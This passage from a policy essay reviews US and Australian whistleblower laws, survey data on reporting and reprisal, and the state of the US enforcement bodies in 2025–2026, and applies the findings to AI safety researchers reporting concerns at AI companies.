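In 2001 a federal appeals court narrowed the Act in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*. It held that an employee who confronts a wrongdoer about the wrongdoer's own misconduct discloses nothing, because the wrongdoer already knows about it. It also denied protection to reports that employees make through normal channels as part of their ordinary duties. A rule like that would leave much of what an AI safety researcher reports unprotected. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 restored protection in both situations, although some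 employees who report problems as part of their job must prove more. It also added the conditional protection that EPA scientists rely on when they disclose censorship of research.

### The federal surveys of 1992 and 2010

The MSPB also surveys federal staff. It drew random samples from personnel records in 1992, when 13,432 of 20,851 people replied (64%), and in 2010, when about 42,000 of 71,970 did (58%). The last two surveys of federal scientists by the Union of Concerned Scientists had response rates of 7% and 4%. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares the answers:

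| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 18% | 11% |
| Of those, told someone | 60% | 65% |
| Of those, told their immediate supervisor | 36% | 33% |
| Of those who told someone, became known as the source | 53% | 43% |
| Of those who became known, met reprisal or a threat of it | 37% | 36% |

The 65% who told someone in 2010 include people who told only a relative or a colleague. Respondents could choose several answers, so the published figures show only that the share who told someone able to act was between 33%, the share who told their supervisor, and 65%. The estimate for the EPA's scientific staff, between a third and a half, falls within this range.

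Most of these reports had little in common with a safety finding. In 2010, people usually named waste as the most serious problem they had seen, and only 5% named a danger to public health or safety.

Reprisal did not become less common among people whose identity became known. Both surveys came after the 1989 Act, so they can't show its initial effect. Congress strengthened the law in 1994 and agencies trained far more of their staff about their rights, but with no measurable effect on this group. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the surveys could have missed a small improvement.

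However, fewer people became known as the source of a report. If only those people faced reprisal, the share of all whistleblowers who faced it fell from about 20% to 15%. Secrecy would account for almost all of that drop, since managers threatened or punished known sources about as often as before.

A whistleblower's identity is harder to keep secret in a small team. One inspector general told the MSPB that wrongdoers can often work out who reported them from circumstantial evidence. Another advised people to let investigators name them if only a handful of employees know the facts, because this would make it easier to prove later that a manager knew who had reported. The same reasoning could apply to an AI safety researcher whose experiment involved only two colleagues.

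About 400 respondents in 2010 said they had experienced reprisal or been threatened with it in the past year. Of these, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, which the Act generally doesn't cover. Half said they had received a poor appraisal, which the Act does cover. Only 9% complained to the Office of Special Counsel and 4% to the MSPB, while 26% did nothing.

Those 400 people were about 1% of respondents, which would mean roughly 20,000 people in a federal workforce of about two million. In fiscal year 2010 the Office of Special Counsel received 1,051 complaints of whistleblower reprisal, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Official complaints therefore covered only a small part of the reprisal that staff believed they had suffered. The survey also missed people who had lost their federal jobs and not returned.

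### The enforcement bodies in 2025 and 2026

The MSPB can help whistleblowers only if it is able to decide their cases. It has three seats, and under the 1978 law a president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bednar (2026), in *The Merit Systems Protection Board’s Independence Is Dead*, calls the board "a shell of its former self".

From 2017 to 2022 the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) had one member or none, too few to rule on appeals. About 3,800 cases piled up, and the board did not clear them until autumn 2024. Government Executive (2025) reports that the board was down to one member again by July 2025, after President Trump fired one member and another's term ended. By late May 2025 it had received 11,166 appeals, many from people who lost their jobs in the administration's cuts. MSPB's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* projected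 a staff of 171 by the end of fiscal year 2025, down from 214 in 2018.

A second member joined in October 2025, which gave the board enough members to rule, according to MSPB's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But if either member withdraws from a case, the board cannot rule on it. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this happened in about 40% of workers' appeals against a judge's decision.

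Under rules of July 2026, the administration has also moved several kinds of appeal from the board to the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the government's personnel policy (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

Since 9 March 2026, about 50,000 employees in jobs that the administration considers influential on policy have worked at will, and those who allege whistleblower reprisal have had to complain to their own agency instead of the Office of Special Counsel. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that the agency's head or general counsel will decide these complaints. These employees are in much the same position as someone at an AI company who has to rely on the company's raising-concerns policy.

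The Office of Special Counsel describes its own performance more favorably. In *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, Baldis credits its career staff with some of the strongest results in its history, despite a government shutdown that furloughed employees for 43 days. Strong results could come from better enforcement, more reprisal, or both.

Some members of Congress want to let whistleblowers bypass these agencies. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reports on a proposal from Virginia Democrats in September, when the administration was considering drastically expanding non-disclosure agreements for federal staff. SB 53 already lets employees go straight to court, so their cases don't depend on whether a board has enough members.

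### Australian agencies under the same laws

A. J. Brown of Griffith University has led two large studies called "Whistling While They Work". *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) presents the first, which surveyed 7,663 officials at 118 agencies in 2006 and 2007. Over the previous two years, 71% of them had direct evidence of wrongdoing, compared with 11% of US federal staff over one year. The actual difference between the countries was probably much smaller, because the Australian questionnaire listed 38 kinds of behaviour, including workplace grievances such as bullying.

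Of all respondents, 61% had seen something they considered at least somewhat serious, and 28% had formally reported the most serious case. If everyone who reported a case considered it at least somewhat serious, about 46% of those who had seen such a case reported one.

Differences between agencies are more informative than this average. Among people who saw very or extremely serious wrongdoing, 29% did not report it or do anything else about it. The share was below 10% at some agencies, but each of the four jurisdictions in the study (the federal government and three states) had at least one agency where it exceeded 50%. Among people who reported matters of public interest outside their normal role, 22% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The share who said managers had treated them badly was close to zero at some agencies and as high as 46% at others.

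Agencies in the same jurisdiction generally had the same whistleblower law, so the law alone can't explain such wide differences. In agencies where more staff knew about and trusted the law, more of them reported serious wrongdoing, but those who reported were no less likely to suffer for it.

Agencies' own written procedures seemed to help more. Brown and his colleagues rated the procedures of 175 agencies and found only five reasonably strong. Among the 102 agencies that also took part in the staff survey, those with fuller procedures tended to have more reporting, more trust in management and less mistreatment. Better investigations were modestly associated with more reporting. Across 12 agencies studied in detail, 50% of staff who saw wrongdoing reported it in agencies with above-average capacity to investigate, compared with 44% in agencies with average capacity.

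Mistreatment may also discourage people from reporting again. Of all those who had reported, 90% said they would be at least somewhat likely to do so again, compared with 59% of those who said they had suffered for it. The difference is large, though it reflects only people's predictions about their own behavior.

### Fear of reprisal or doubt that anyone will act?

The MSPB concluded that people stay silent more because they doubt that anyone will act than because they fear reprisal. In 2010, 54% of federal staff said that believing nothing would be done would affect their decision to report, compared with 37% who said the same about suspension, demotion or dismissal, and 39% about other kinds of retaliation. But the questionnaire listed worries about appraisals, promotions, awards and training separately. These are also fears of reprisal, so the total share of staff who feared at least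 one kind could easily have exceeded 54%.

Another figure behind the board's conclusion is probably wrong. The report's chart shows that 90% of staff considered it important that someone would correct the problem, and only 62% considered protection from reprisal important. But in the report's appendix, the answers about reprisal add up to 77%. The appendix lists only 2.5% as answering "somewhat important", down from 23.8% in 1992. If the missing answers were also "somewhat important", the total for protection rises from 62% to about 85%. Similar shares called each consideration "very important", at 57% for correcting the problem and 59% for protection.

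These questions went to all staff, most of whom had seen no wrongdoing that year and had to imagine what they would do. The first Australian study asked people about a choice they had faced. Those who had reported mainly cited confidence that someone would act, and protection was less important to them. Those who had stayed silent mainly cited doubt that anyone would act, fear of reprisal, or doubt that management would protect them. EPA staff who had stayed silent also cited both doubt that anyone would act and fear of reprisal. Asking only people who spoke up therefore makes fear look less important than it is. Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers has the same problem.

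Together, the surveys suggest that fear and doubt are about equally important reasons for not reporting, so many people would still stay silent if the fear were removed. Employers could easily reduce the doubt by telling people what happened to their reports. In Brown's second study, half of the ordinary employees who had reported something either didn't know whether anyone had investigated or believed that nobody had.

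The most common worry in the American survey was about having enough proof. About 74% of staff said this would affect their decision, more than said so of fear or doubt about management. Proof is likely to be a bigger obstacle for a researcher with an ambiguous test result than for a clerk who sees a colleague steal. The Act requires only a reasonable belief, but a nervous employee may not know that or trust a manager to accept it.

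### Public servants and company employees compared

The second study, which Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, summarises, surveyed 17,778 people in Australia and New Zealand in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 9,398 worked at 36 public agencies and 8,380 at ten companies and nonprofits. Among people who had seen wrongdoing, 74% in the public sector had reported it, compared with 69% in the private sector. (The published counts give 71% and 66%, perhaps because the percentages leave out incomplete answers.)

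The gap is statistically significant but small, even though the two groups had different legal protection. Australian governments began passing whistleblower laws for public servants in the 1990s, while much stronger protections for company staff took effect only in July 2019, after the survey. If such laws greatly increased reporting, we might expect a wider gap. But the organisations volunteered for the survey, and Brown thinks most were already committed to handling whistleblowing well. Other studies typically find that about half of people who see wrongdoing report it.

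Across both sectors, 42% of those who had reported said that management or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and specialists who described cases involving other staff said there was bad treatment in 34% of them. The 42% can't be compared directly with the first study's 22%, because a third of the reports in the second study concerned only workplace grievances, which the earlier figure left out. Mistreatment in the public sector had changed little in a decade, according to *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, published by IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission.

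Whistleblowers ran the biggest risk when they reported a powerful person. Respondents rated how management had treated them from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). The average was 3.3 when the alleged wrongdoers were ordinary employees and 2.2 when they included senior managers. An AI researcher who accuses an executive of hiding a finding would be in the second situation.

About a quarter of the managers and governance specialists (such as auditors and compliance staff) who reported something as part of their role said management had treated them badly. The share was 46% among governance specialists whose reports went beyond their role. Similarly, a safety researcher might be fairly safe submitting test results the company asked for but much less safe objecting to a launch.

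### Written procedures and what happened in practice

The most direct evidence on written rules comes from the second study's comparison of organisations' policies with their employees' experiences. The comparison used accounts from 38 organisations, 3,310 from people who had reported wrongdoing and 2,994 from managers and specialists. It controlled for differences in the wrongdoing and in respondents' personalities and attitudes.

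In accounts from managers and specialists, stronger written policies were not associated with more support or fairer investigations. In accounts from people who had reported, stronger support policies were associated with less support and more harm.

Strong policies probably didn't cause the harm. An organisation may write a longer policy after handling a case badly, and staff who have read generous promises may judge their treatment more harshly. The measure of policy was also weak, because it relied on one manager or specialist to describe each organisation's rules. With only 38 organisations, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

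Many organisations also failed to do what they said they did. All 36 that answered a question about assessing the risks to people who report said they did so, but only 8% of the people who had reported knew of an assessment in their own case. Where someone had assessed the risks immediately, people rated management's treatment of them at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 where nobody had. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of assessing risks, since well-run organisations are more likely both to do so and to treat people well.

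Awareness of the process, confidence that management would respond, and ethical behaviour in the immediate workplace all predicted better support and fairer investigations. Brown concludes that culture and leadership matter more than written policies. This is plausible and fits the surveys of federal scientists, but the evidence is partly circular because the same people described both the culture and their own treatment, and people whom managers had treated well would naturally think better of the organisation.

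In one exception, where people had little confidence that management would respond, a stronger support policy was associated with more support and less harm, although other outcomes, including how well people felt management had treated them, remained poor. This finding is the closest the surveys come to testing how strong rules work under leaders whom staff distrust, which none of the surveys of federal scientists could do. It suggests that written rules may help most where people can't rely on their leaders.

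The two Australian studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about written procedures. In the first, researchers read the procedures at 102 public-sector agencies and looked at how many people reported. The second study's analysis of policies started with people who had already reported. Good procedures might therefore encourage more people to report without helping them much afterwards.

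### From these companies to AI companies

The similar results for public servants and company staff are the best available evidence that findings from government apply to private employers. But the comparison includes only ten private organisations, and most established employees in Australia can challenge an unfair dismissal, while American AI researchers are typically employed at will. The type of wrongdoing closest to what an AI safety researcher might report, a threat to public health, safety or the environment, was also the least common of the 15 types that people reported.

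The results weaken a common objection to protecting whistleblowers, that staff will take company secrets to journalists. In the first study, 97% of public-interest whistleblowers went to someone inside their agency first. According to Griffith University, less than 1% of whistleblowers in the second study went to the media, and only after trying internal or regulatory channels.
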